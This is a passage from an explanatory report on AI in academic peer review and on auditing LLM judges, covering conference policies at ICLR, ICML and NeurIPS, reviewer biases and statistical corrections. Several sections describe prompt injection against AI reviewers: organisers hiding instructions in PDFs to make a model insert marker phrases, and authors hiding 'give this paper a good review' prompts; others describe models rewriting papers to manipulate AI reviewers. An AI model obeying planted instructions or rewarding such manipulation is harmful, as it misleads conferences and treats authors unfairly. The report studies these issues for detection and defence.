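Here "human reviews" includes those that people wrote with some help from AI.

The conclusion that AI reviews are less informative rests on how well scores predict the area chair's decision, a test that favours the human scores. Area chairs see the scores before they decide, so a score can predict the decision because it influenced the area chair. A typical ICLR paper had about four reviews, and people wrote most of them. Suppose an area chair averages the scores of three people and one AI. The human scores make up three quarters of the average, so they will predict the decision better than the AI score does, even if the AI is as good a judge as each person.

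The second row of the table supports this explanation, because the gap shrinks from 0.112 to 0.047 when each paper has at least two reviews of each kind. The remaining gap may mean that AI reviews are worse, or that area chairs recognised the style and gave them less weight. The detector examines only text, so it can't show who chose the AI reviews' scores. A reviewer could paste in a model's comments and choose the score themselves.

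In a fair test, experts who hadn't seen any of the reviews would judge a random sample of the papers again, so neither set of scores could influence them.

### Criticism from the appendix

Newer models seem to look for faults in different parts of a paper. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked four of the latest GPT and Claude models to review papers from recent conferences that had at least 15 pages of appendix, the extra material after the main text. A model then traced each criticism to the part of the paper it came from.

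On 200 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, an average of 62.0% of the models' criticisms drew on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024. The share for GPT-5, an older model, stayed below 30% on recent papers, so such heavy use of the appendix appears to be fairly new.

The 62.0% includes any criticism that relies even partly on the appendix. One AI review, for example, pointed out that an equation in the main text didn't match a setting reported in the appendix. Criticisms that came from the appendix alone made up 14.2% of the AI total and 4.4% of the human total. The AI share is still about three times the human share, but most of the criticisms in the 62.0% also involve the main text, and checking one part of a paper against another is useful.

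Of the human criticisms that involved the appendix, 32% were about presentation, often because the authors had moved something essential out of the main text. Only 2% of the AI criticisms involving the appendix were about presentation. The AI reviews instead focused on the need for more experiments and statistical tests, and rarely criticised the opening pages, where authors explain why the problem matters. This fits the AAAI survey, in which people praised the AI's technical detail and complained about its judgement of importance. Ghosh and colleagues concede that many of the AI's points were valid, but they didn't measure how many. They began the study after their own papers had received reviews of this kind, so they had a personal interest in the question.

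They also found that the reviews people post at ICLR have changed. Each figure below is based on 200 papers, with one randomly chosen review per paper.

| Conference | Criticisms that drew on the appendix |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2021 | 10.5% |
| ICLR 2022 | 8.4% |
| ICLR 2023 | 8.4% |
| ICLR 2024 | 6.4% |
| ICLR 2025 | 6.1% |
| ICLR 2026 | 11.3% |
| ICLR 2027 | 27.6% |

Reviewers wrote the last set shortly after the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If x is the share of criticisms that came from AI models, and the rest followed the old human pattern, then

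27.6 = 62.0x + 8.4(1 − x)

This gives x ≈ 0.36, so AI models would have supplied roughly a third of the criticisms in ICLR 2027 reviews. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the rise. Appendices may also have become longer, but gradual lengthening is unlikely to have more than doubled the share in one year.

AI models did all the classifying, which is another source of error. GPT-6.1 Sol traced the human criticisms and linked few of them to the appendix, so it can't have wrongly linked many. For the AI reviews, however, each model classified its own criticisms. A model that tends to draw on the appendix while reviewing may also tend to name it as the source afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues checked a sample by hand but gave no error rate. Two people could settle the matter by tracing a few hundred criticisms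 without knowing who wrote them. The objection applies less to the rise in the posted reviews, provided that the same model classified every year's reviews.

### Prestige and confident writing

AI reviewers can also respond to details unrelated to the research. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) varied the author details on papers given to models. The models consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. Seniority and past publications could also affect the decision on borderline papers. Gender had smaller effects, and only in some models.

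The bias was stronger in the probabilities assigned to each possible score than in the final scores. For example, a model might give a paper a 6 whether its authors come from a famous university or an obscure one. With the obscure university, it might assign a 70% probability to a 6 and 30% to a 5, for an average of 5.7. With the famous one, the 30% might go to a 7 instead, for an average of 6.3. An audit of the final scores alone would find no difference, but the preference could still change a close decision.

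In *Prestige over merit* (2025), showing AI reviewers the authors' identities reduced the share of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, although the manuscripts were identical. That was about a quarter of the average rejection rate, which was only about 7%. Papers from less prestigious institutions received lower quality scores in every field. After correction for multiple comparisons, the penalties remained significant in all three fields when the AI acted as an editor, but only in the physical sciences when it acted as a reviewer.

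Both AAAI and ICLR hide authors' names from reviewers, which removes the most direct cue, but a model that can search the web might still find a copy that names the authors. The AAAI system instructed GPT-5 to ignore preprints, the versions that authors post online before review. This instruction was a sensible precaution, but it depended on the model following it.

Hiding authors' names doesn't prevent bias from writing style. A 2026 study of peer review, also called *Style Over Substance*, had models rewrite papers to sound either more or less confident while trying to keep the scientific content the same. AI reviewers consistently rewarded the more confident versions. Authors who suspect that an AI will review their paper therefore have a reason to sound surer than their results justify, or to have another model rewrite the paper to appeal to the reviewer.

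### AI feedback for human reviewers

ICLR 2025 used AI more modestly. Its system, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), commented on the human reviews and left people to judge the papers. It checked the reviews for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. If a reviewer only called a paper "not novel", for example, the system might prompt the reviewer to name the earlier work it resembled.

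The system used five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two read the paper and the review and suggested comments, one merged the suggestions, one removed mistakes and nitpicking, and the last formatted the result. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them. The system did not receive the review scores.

This was a randomised trial, so its evidence about cause and effect is stronger than ICLR 2026's. The organisers randomly chose 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. The system sent comments on 18,946 of the chosen reviews and none on the others, mostly because it found nothing to improve in them. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

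That comparison slightly favours the system, because it leaves out the chosen reviews that were already good. Counting all 22,467 gives a revision rate of at least 22.4%, still 13 points higher than the control group's. Reviewers who revised after receiving comments added 80 words on average, but those who chose to revise may have been more conscientious to begin with. Comparing everyone in the two groups shows that the feedback added only about 14 words per review.

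Longer reviews aren't necessarily better, so Thakkar and colleagues had researchers compare the original and revised versions without knowing which was which. The researchers found the revised ones clearer and more informative. Reviewers who received feedback also had longer discussions with authors and were more likely to change their scores afterwards. Thakkar and colleagues see this as a sign of greater engagement, but they had no independent measure of the papers' quality to show whether the new scores were more accurate.

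## ICML 2026: banning, detecting and gaming AI reviews

ICLR 2026 let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it. ICML 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning, banned AI for most of its reviewers and hid markers in the papers to catch those who broke the ban. It also ran a randomised experiment to test whether the ban changed the results. The conference received 24,661 papers, nearly four times as many as in 2023.

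### The two policies

ICML had banned AI from reviewing altogether in 2025. For 2026, ICML published two policies:

- The ban (Policy A) prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing. It excused only accidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers.
- The limited-help policy (Policy B) let reviewers use a model to understand a paper, explore related work and polish their own text. They couldn't ask it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline, questions for the authors or a complete review.

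Authors could require the ban for their paper or allow either policy. Kim, Deng and colleagues report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) that authors required the ban for 29.4% of main-track papers. Of the 16,824 reviewers who gave a preference, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred limited help and 49.9% accepted either.

Each reviewer then received one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Papers that required the ban went only to reviewers under the ban, while other papers could have reviewers under either policy or a mix of both. Reviewers who required the ban for their own papers also had to be willing to review under it, so nobody could demand AI-free reviews and insist on using AI to review other people's papers.

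The ban applied to 63% of reviewers, although far fewer had asked for it, because it covered most of those who accepted either policy as well. It didn't apply to anyone who preferred limited AI help.

### How the markers worked

The organisers describe their enforcement in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026):

1. For each paper, a program picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.
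2. It added an instruction to the PDF that a person wouldn't normally see, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. The organisers searched the submitted reviews for the two phrases.
4. A person checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

This process flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban. ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the conference because they had written more than half of their reviews with AI.

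ICML's harshest penalty was to reject 497 papers whose designated reviewers had been flagged. Under its reciprocal reviewing system, a paper's authors designate one of themselves to review other submissions, and 398 of the 506 flagged reviewers had this role. A co-author who had followed every rule could therefore have a paper rejected because of a review someone else wrote.

With penalties like these, false accusations would be very serious. The organisers put the chance of even one false flag, across all the reviews under the ban, at 0.0001. The chance is so low because the phrases are random. If a human-written review happens to contain k of the N phrases on the list, the probability that it contains both of the chosen ones is

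P(false flag) = k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With N = 170,000 and k = 8, this is about one in 500 million. Multiplying by 53,000 reviews gives roughly 0.0001, so the organisers' figure is plausible if a typical review contains about eight of the listed phrases by chance.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method that ICML adapted in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They choose the phrases independently of the paper's content, so the calculation doesn't depend on assumptions about how AI-written text usually sounds. A detector based on writing style is riskier. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, it could produce hundreds of false accusations at a conference of this size.

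### What the markers missed

The low false-alarm rate means that the flagged reviewers almost certainly used AI, but it doesn't show how many others did. The 795 flags would mean about 1,000 reviews were written with AI if ICML's markers caught 80% of them, or about 16,000 if the markers caught 5%, and the chance of a false flag could be 0.0001 in either case.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and pastes its answer into the review form. A reviewer could remove the marker or edit the text afterwards, and a model might ignore the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. That figure leaves out reviewers who edited the answer or never uploaded the PDF, so it doesn't measure the share of violations caught.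 The method was also publicly known for almost the entire review period.

An anonymous survey in July 2026 gives a better idea of how many violators the markers missed. Kim and colleagues received 1,486 responses from reviewers and area chairs. Of the 732 respondents who said they had reviewed under the ban, 165 (22.5%) reported using AI. The survey excluded the 506 reviewers ICML had already caught, who were about 4.5% of everyone under the ban. If the survey is representative, ICML caught roughly one violator in six.

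The survey may not be representative, since well under a tenth of those eligible responded. Reviewers who had won awards for their work were overrepresented, but adjusting for this barely changed the result, to 23.3%. Some people may have been reluctant to admit breaking the rules, even anonymously, which would make the true figure higher.

The AI-text detector Pangram, which also supplied the ICLR 2026 labels, classified only 52.2% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. Some of the rest may be false alarms, or reviews that a permitted grammar checker had changed. The extent of AI use is therefore uncertain, but both estimates are far above the 1.5% of reviews that the markers flagged.

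The policy allowing limited AI help was hard to enforce too. Of the 425 respondents under that policy, 36.5% reported at least one use it prohibited, such as drafting part of a review. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about the rules. Although 91.5% of respondents under this policy had used AI, the markers flagged only 2.9% of its roughly 34,000 reviews, so this method evidently misses most AI use.

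### The randomised experiment

To test whether the choice of policy mattered, Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed limited help and randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban. The table compares these 1,686 papers with the other 15,191.

| Outcome | Ban | Limited help |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
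| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the review, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews written under the policy allowing limited AI help were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher.

A second experiment took 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either policy and randomly assigned each to one of the two. On 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, the groups' average scores differed by only 0.002 points. Reviews written with limited AI help allowed were about 5.5% longer, but this time area chairs did not rate them higher.

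Review length may explain part of the higher rating in the first experiment, because the difference fell from 0.08 to 0.04 after adjusting for it. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022, another large AI conference, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text. The ratings also don't show whether the criticisms in a review were correct.

These experiments tested the effect of assigning a policy, which is different from the effect of using AI. Many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, and some under limited help didn't use it. In simplified form,

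effect of the policy = difference in AI use × effect of AI use

Pangram labeled 58.8% of reviews as human-written among papers moved to the ban, compared with 37.0% among those that stayed under limited help, so AI use differed by about 22 percentage points. If using AI raised a reviewer's score by half a point, allowing limited help would raise the average score by only about 0.11 points.

The first experiment was large enough to detect that. Given the published spread of scores, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about ±0.04 points. On these assumptions, AI use is unlikely to have raised scores by much more than a quarter of a point on average. It could still have raised some scores and lowered others.

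But this result applies only to reviewers whose behaviour depended on the policy. Reviewers who would have had a model write the whole review under either policy produce the same kind of review in both groups, so comparing the groups can't show how fully AI-written reviews affect a paper's score. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that AI reviewers working alone gave much higher scores than people did.

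NeurIPS 2026 is running a more direct test. According to Baumann and colleagues, the conference randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with a model they can use freely, or with a model that gives structured help. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which group produced them.

### Hidden markers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS 2026 also uses hidden markers in its regular reviewing. Reviewers may use chatbots for background research but may not upload papers to them, because submissions are confidential. The Transmitter reported that some reviewers found the markers and objected publicly (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, republished in The Scientist, 2026).

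Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that setting a trap on the assumption of bad faith damages the relationship that peer review depends on. He initially rejected a paper because he wrongly thought its authors had planted the hidden text, and he changed his mind only after finding similar text in a second paper.

The organisers responded that they write to every reviewer who reports a marker, asking them not to penalise the paper. They declined to discuss the markers in detail because that would make them less effective. This doesn't help authors whose reviewers reject a paper without reporting the hidden text. Area chairs could reduce this risk by checking every review that accuses authors of hiding instructions.

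Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same hidden text in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, ICML's calculation of the false-alarm rate wouldn't apply, because that calculation assumes phrases are chosen at random for each paper. The phrases that The Scientist reports are also ordinary enough that a reviewer might write them without AI. NeurIPS would then need other evidence before punishing anyone.

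Atito mainly objected that conferences blame reviewers for wider problems with peer review. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post about the ICML case, similarly criticises the organisers for assuming that everyone is cheating. It also predicts that reviewers will soon check a paper for markers before giving it to a model.

Nihar Shah, who led the enforcement at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, calls hidden markers feasible and says researchers overwhelmingly supported them. In their own account, Agarwal and colleagues argue that trust in the process will suffer unless a conference acts against people who break rules they agreed to.

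ICML's organisers have the better argument on trust. Researchers had asked for AI-free reviews of 7,041 papers, and that promise would mean little if nobody checked. But the critics are probably right that the method won't last. Even some ICML survey respondents who praised the markers thought they were already obsolete. Smaller workloads would at least address one of the reasons reviewers gave for breaking the rules.

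### Rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer

Authors can also take advantage of AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues tested whether a language model could raise a paper's AI review score by rewriting the text, without any new research:

1. An AI reviewer read one of 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers and gave it a score from 1 to 10.
2. A second model received the paper's source text and the AI review, and rewrote the paper in a single attempt.
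3. The AI reviewer scored the new version.

They used four rewriting prompts, two models to rewrite the papers (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three to review them (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). They tested all 24 combinations on each of the 60 papers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents.

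GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues consider consistent with self-preference. But both rewriting models were GPT models, so the difference could also arise because GPT reviewers respond more to any rewriting. Adding Claude as a rewriter would help separate the two explanations.

Baumann and colleagues say the models added no experiments and made mostly stylistic changes, such as using more cautious words like "may" and more emphatic ones like "robust". A higher score may still be fair if these changes made a paper clearer, but the edits that did change the content mostly added interpretations that the results didn't support. A rewritten paper could therefore get a higher score while becoming less accurate.

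This is good evidence that the AI reviewers rewarded some changes they shouldn't have, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.45 points was undeserved. One of the four prompts also told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer, so the average doesn't reflect ordinary editing alone. Experts could help settle how much was undeserved by rating the original and rewritten versions without knowing which was which. If they rated the rewrites 0.2 points higher, for example, better writing might explain nearly half of the increase.

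Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, also found that rewording could raise AI review scores in several disciplines without changing the science.

Some authors have instead hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports examples in a preprint and a journal article. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted the journal article in November 2026 for breaching its editorial policies. The authors confirmed what they had done, according to the retraction notice quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*.

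Rewriting a paper to appeal to AI reviewers is much harder to prohibit than hiding instructions in it. ICML bans hidden instructions but lets authors use AI for writing, and an editor can't easily tell whether an author rewrote a paragraph for human readers or for a model.

### Why authors would write for the judge

An increase of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale can matter a lot near the acceptance threshold. Suppose a conference accepts the quarter of papers with the highest AI scores, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and rewriting adds 0.45 points to any paper. The table shows a randomly chosen paper's chance of acceptance.

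| | No other authors rewrite | All other authors rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| This author doesn't rewrite | 25% | 13% |
| This author rewrites | 41% | 25% |

Rewriting improves an author's chances whatever other authors do. But if all authors do it, the threshold rises by 0.45 points and each paper's chance of acceptance returns to 25%. An author who then refuses to rewrite has only about half that chance.

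The real advantage would depend on how widely the scores vary and how much weight the AI score carries. If a conference averaged one AI score with three human scores, and rewriting the paper didn't affect the human scores, the paper's average would rise by only about 0.11 points.

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers are more vulnerable to manipulation than human reviewers because they share the same weaknesses. Human reviewers also have biases that authors can exploit, but those biases differ, so a style that impresses one reviewer may annoy another. When thousands of reviews come from a few similar models, an author can test changes to a paper on the same models and expect the successful changes to work again.

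Widespread rewriting could also make papers more alike, so unusual but valuable ways of presenting research might become less common. The average similarity between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting, on a measure like the one used to compare reviews.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that conferences test AI reviewers against this kind of manipulation before using them. A conference could rewrite a sample of old papers and measure how much the scores change. It could also remove much of the incentive by leaving scores out of AI reviews, as AAAI-26 did, and giving the reviews no role in the decision. Authors might still tailor their papers to the model, since a favourable AI review could influence the people who read it.

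## What a human audit can and cannot guarantee

Authors can rewrite a paper to get a higher score from an AI reviewer, and developers can tune a model to do the same with an AI judge. To find out how far off the resulting scores are, people have to regrade a sample of the same work. This audit can correct an average score and give it a valid margin of error, but it can't guarantee any single grade, and it can't be more accurate than the people doing the grading.

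### Working back from the judge's score

The pass-rate formula from the first section gives the average score, p, that a judge will report:

p = (q1 + q0 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0)

An auditor who knows the judge's sensitivity, q1, and its specificity, q0, can solve for the true rate, θ. Subtracting (1 − q0) from each side and dividing by (q1 + q0 − 1) gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. If a judge has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, like a typical judge in the Singapore study, the formula corrects a reported score of 85.5% to 0.105 / 0.21, or 50%. The formula fails if q0 and q1 add up to 1, because the judge then accepts good and bad answers equally often and its score contains no information about their quality.

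In practice the auditor has to estimate q0 and q1:

1. People label a set of answers that the judge has also graded. This is the calibration set.
2. Among the answers people call good, the share that the judge accepted is the estimate of q1.
3. Among the answers people call bad, the share that the judge rejected is the estimate of q0.
4. The judge grades the full test set, and the auditor puts its pass rate and the two estimates into the formula.

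*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to reviews of papers from Nature journals. The study used GPT-5.4 to identify when two reviewers had made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. It found matches in about 5% to 8% of pairs that included a human reviewer and about 20% of pairs of AI reviewers. The correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but barely changes a rate of 20%. It matters most for rare events, because false matches can outnumber true ones when most pairs are unrelated.

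### The price of the correction

The corrected score is less certain than the raw one, because q0 and q1 are themselves estimates. Suppose the judge grades n answers and the calibration set contains m1 good answers and m0 bad ones. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Collecting more AI verdicts shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human labels. A weak judge makes all three terms larger because it makes the denominator small.

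For example, an AI judge accepts 90% of right answers (q1 = 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (q0 = 0.7). It grades 1,000 answers from a model that is right 60% of the time, and humans label 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure the judge's error rates. The raw score is 66%, plus or minus 3 points, so its interval excludes the true value of 60%. The corrected score is 60%, plus or minus about 10 points. With unlimited AI verdicts and the same human labels, the margin would still be about 8 points.

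But if people had graded 200 random answers without the judge, the margin of error would have been about 7 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both before this correction can beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case of a model that is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough by their calculation, though GPT-4.1-mini was on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

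They also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than ten points, but it is an unusually easy case. The reported score is 30%, which is what this judge would give a model that is always wrong. The corrected interval can't go below zero, which cuts off about half of it. For the model that is right 60% of the time, an interval that narrow would take about 560 labels.

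Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Using the judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as using human labels alone. The largest saving, about 31%, came when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

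Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out the work of finding enough good and bad answers to label. In the Singapore study, only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so people would have to read about 1,300 items to find 100 invalid ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate estimates of q0 and q1. People grade a random sample of the items that the judge has graded, and the auditor calculates

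estimate = judge's mean over all items + mean of (human − judge) over the sample

Suppose a judge passes 72% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 400, it passes 73% and people pass 56%, a gap of 17 points. Subtracting that gap from 72% gives an estimate that people would pass 55% of all 10,000 answers.

If the sample is random, this estimate is exactly unbiased for the average human verdict on all the items. Across all the samples an auditor might draw, the average gap between human and judge verdicts equals the gap in the full set, so adding the sample gap to the judge's mean gives the human mean on average. This holds even if the judge is biased, careless or built to mislead, as long as its verdicts don't depend on which items the auditor draws.

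"Unbiased" means right on average over many possible samples, so any one estimate can still be off. The size of the likely error depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. A refined version, PPI++, controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human mean in the sample + λ × (judge's mean over all items − judge's mean in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. With the best λ, the effective number of human labels increases by a factor of up to 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If the judge above accepts 90% of the good answers and half of the bad ones, ρ is about 0.44, and 400 labels give about the same precision as 500 would without the judge. If the judge is uninformative, the best λ is close to zero, so the auditor loses little by including it.

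Methods of this kind can only modestly reduce the number of human labels needed to evaluate the newest models. Feuer and colleagues cite an earlier result that such methods can at best halve that number when a judge is only as accurate as the model it grades.

### Thirty labels and an Amazon search test

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied the method to product search at Amazon, measuring the share of the top four search results that were relevant. With human labels for 30 searches alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 searches cut it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would have achieved.

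Most of those AI verdicts were unnecessary, since 3,000 searches gave nearly the same precision. A standard error of 3.50 still means a margin of about 7 points either way, which is far too wide to tell two similar systems apart.

Amazon also compared three versions of a working search system. Experts spent two hours producing 100 labels, and a model supplied 8,400 verdicts. The raw AI scores couldn't separate the versions, because the judge inflated all three by similar amounts. The corrected scores put one version first, and daily sales rose by 4.07% when Amazon tried it on real shoppers. This is encouraging, but a random guess would have picked the best of three versions a third of the time.

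### How many items people must grade

An audit can limit an error rate surprisingly cheaply. If people grade 300 random items and find no errors, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would leave a sample of 300 free of errors only 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

One error in the sample raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

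Comparing two similar systems takes far more work. The number of random items needed per system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two true pass rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of this size four times in five.

| Aim | Random items to grade |
|---|---|
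| Limit the error rate to about 1%, if people find no errors | 300 |
| Estimate a pass rate near 50% to within 5 points | 385 |
| Estimate it to within 2 points | 2,400 |
| Estimate it to within 1 point | 9,600 |
| Tell a 52% system from a 50% one | 9,800 per system |

Testing both systems on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. If their successes and failures have a correlation of 0.5, the last figure falls to about 4,900 questions, with two answers to grade for each. At a dollar or more per human verdict, settling a two-point gap would still cost about $10,000 or more, and many leaderboards rank models by smaller gaps.

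Adding an AI judge to a human audit may not greatly reduce the number of tasks people need to grade. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared successive versions of coding agents and found that adding a judge to an audit of 80 tasks narrowed the uncertainty interval by only 5%, about as much as grading nine more tasks would.

A low limit on the error rate can also allow many errors. One percent of the 9.69 million written answers in Texas's spring 2024 reading tests would be about 97,000 answers. The Massachusetts fault affected 0.19% of essays, so a random sample of 300 would have included none of the affected essays more than half the time. Even the state's re-read of 10% of essays apparently didn't reveal the fault.

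### Choosing which items people see

Auditors can select doubtful items more often than others, provided that they still choose at random and correct for the unequal chances afterwards. An item that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten items in the average, and one that was certain to be selected counts as one.

Choi and colleagues grouped answers by how confident the model said it was and sampled at random within each group. The confidence figures don't need to be accurate, since they are only used to sort the answers. For GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy was 80.5%, 200 labels divided among the groups in proportion to their size gave a typical error of 2.5 points. A simple random sample of 200 would give about 2.8.

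Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.6 points, much worse than having no plan for dividing the labels, because most answers fell into one or two groups and those groups got too few labels.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a more flexible method. It selects new items based on earlier labels, and its intervals remain valid whenever the auditor stops. In simulations, the intervals stayed valid when every judge was too generous, when the judges' errors were highly correlated, and when all the judges failed on the same 8% of items. The guarantee came from selecting items at random, so poor judges only made the audit less efficient.

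Other methods try to correct the verdicts that nobody checks. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human labels to adjust a judge's confidence for groups of comparisons, such as those where one answer is longer or was written by a model from the judge's own family. The method guarantees a limit on the average error in each group, and this guarantee is strongest for biases the auditor named in advance. A bias nobody has thought of may remain if the numerical representation of the text doesn't capture it.

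In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare unchecked verdicts with ones that people have confirmed, and reverse the unchecked verdicts that look least like the confirmed ones. This works only if good verdicts resemble one another and bad ones look different. An auditor who doubts that assumption could send the dissimilar verdicts to a person instead of reversing them.

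Feuer and colleagues offer a guarantee that requires no human labels. They measure how much a judge's scores move when irrelevant details change, then shrink the scores and add random noise so that such changes are unlikely to move them by more than a set amount. The guarantee covers one fixed set of items and biases no larger than those measured. It doesn't cover accuracy, because stable scores can still be wrong.

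### Corrections that don't carry over

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the figures. Models A and B from the first section show the danger, because the judge rejects 70% of A's bad answers but only 50% of B's. An auditor who labels only A's answers gets q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. B's reported 72% then becomes

(0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.6 = 70%

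B's true rate is 55%. The correction fixes A's score at 60%, so B's false lead grows from 6 points to 10.

Li explains the size of the error. Suppose δ is the amount by which the new model's reported score rises just because the judge's error rates have changed. After correction with the old rates, the score is too high by

δ / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The judge accepts an extra 20% of B's bad answers, which make up 45% of the total, so δ is 9 points. Dividing δ by 0.6 gives 15 points.

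Li then tested the problem on 20 pairs of agent versions, using 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and three judges. Reusing the old version's error rates raised the error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this increase came from noise in the estimated rates, which the division also magnifies. Li used test results as the reference standard but doesn't treat them as the truth, because the tests are also flawed. Human review of the patches is still to come.

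The same problem can arise when comparing two models of the same generation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead under each method, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | none |
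| Raw AI verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a wrong result with high confidence, and the separate correction was too uncertain to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the lead right, but its interval did not contain the true lead. Fiedler's intervals depend on how the questions were split into labelled and test sets, so an unlucky split may explain the miss.

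Fiedler recommends that reports include q0, q1 and q0 + q1 − 1 for every model, with intervals. A large difference between models is a reason not to share a correction, but sharing one isn't necessarily safe when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, with a difference within the margin of error, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points.

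*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows how much the choice of error rates can matter. Its two AI judges looked for wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult pictures for testing image recognition. Correcting their results with error rates from four other sets of images gave estimates from 42% to 87% for the share of wrong labels in the part of the collection they judged. Using error rates measured against human labels gave an estimate of 48%.

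Differences in difficulty alone can make a correction inaccurate, even within a single benchmark. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found that applying rates from a full set of comparisons overcorrected the scores on its easier subsets.

### When the judge or the system changes

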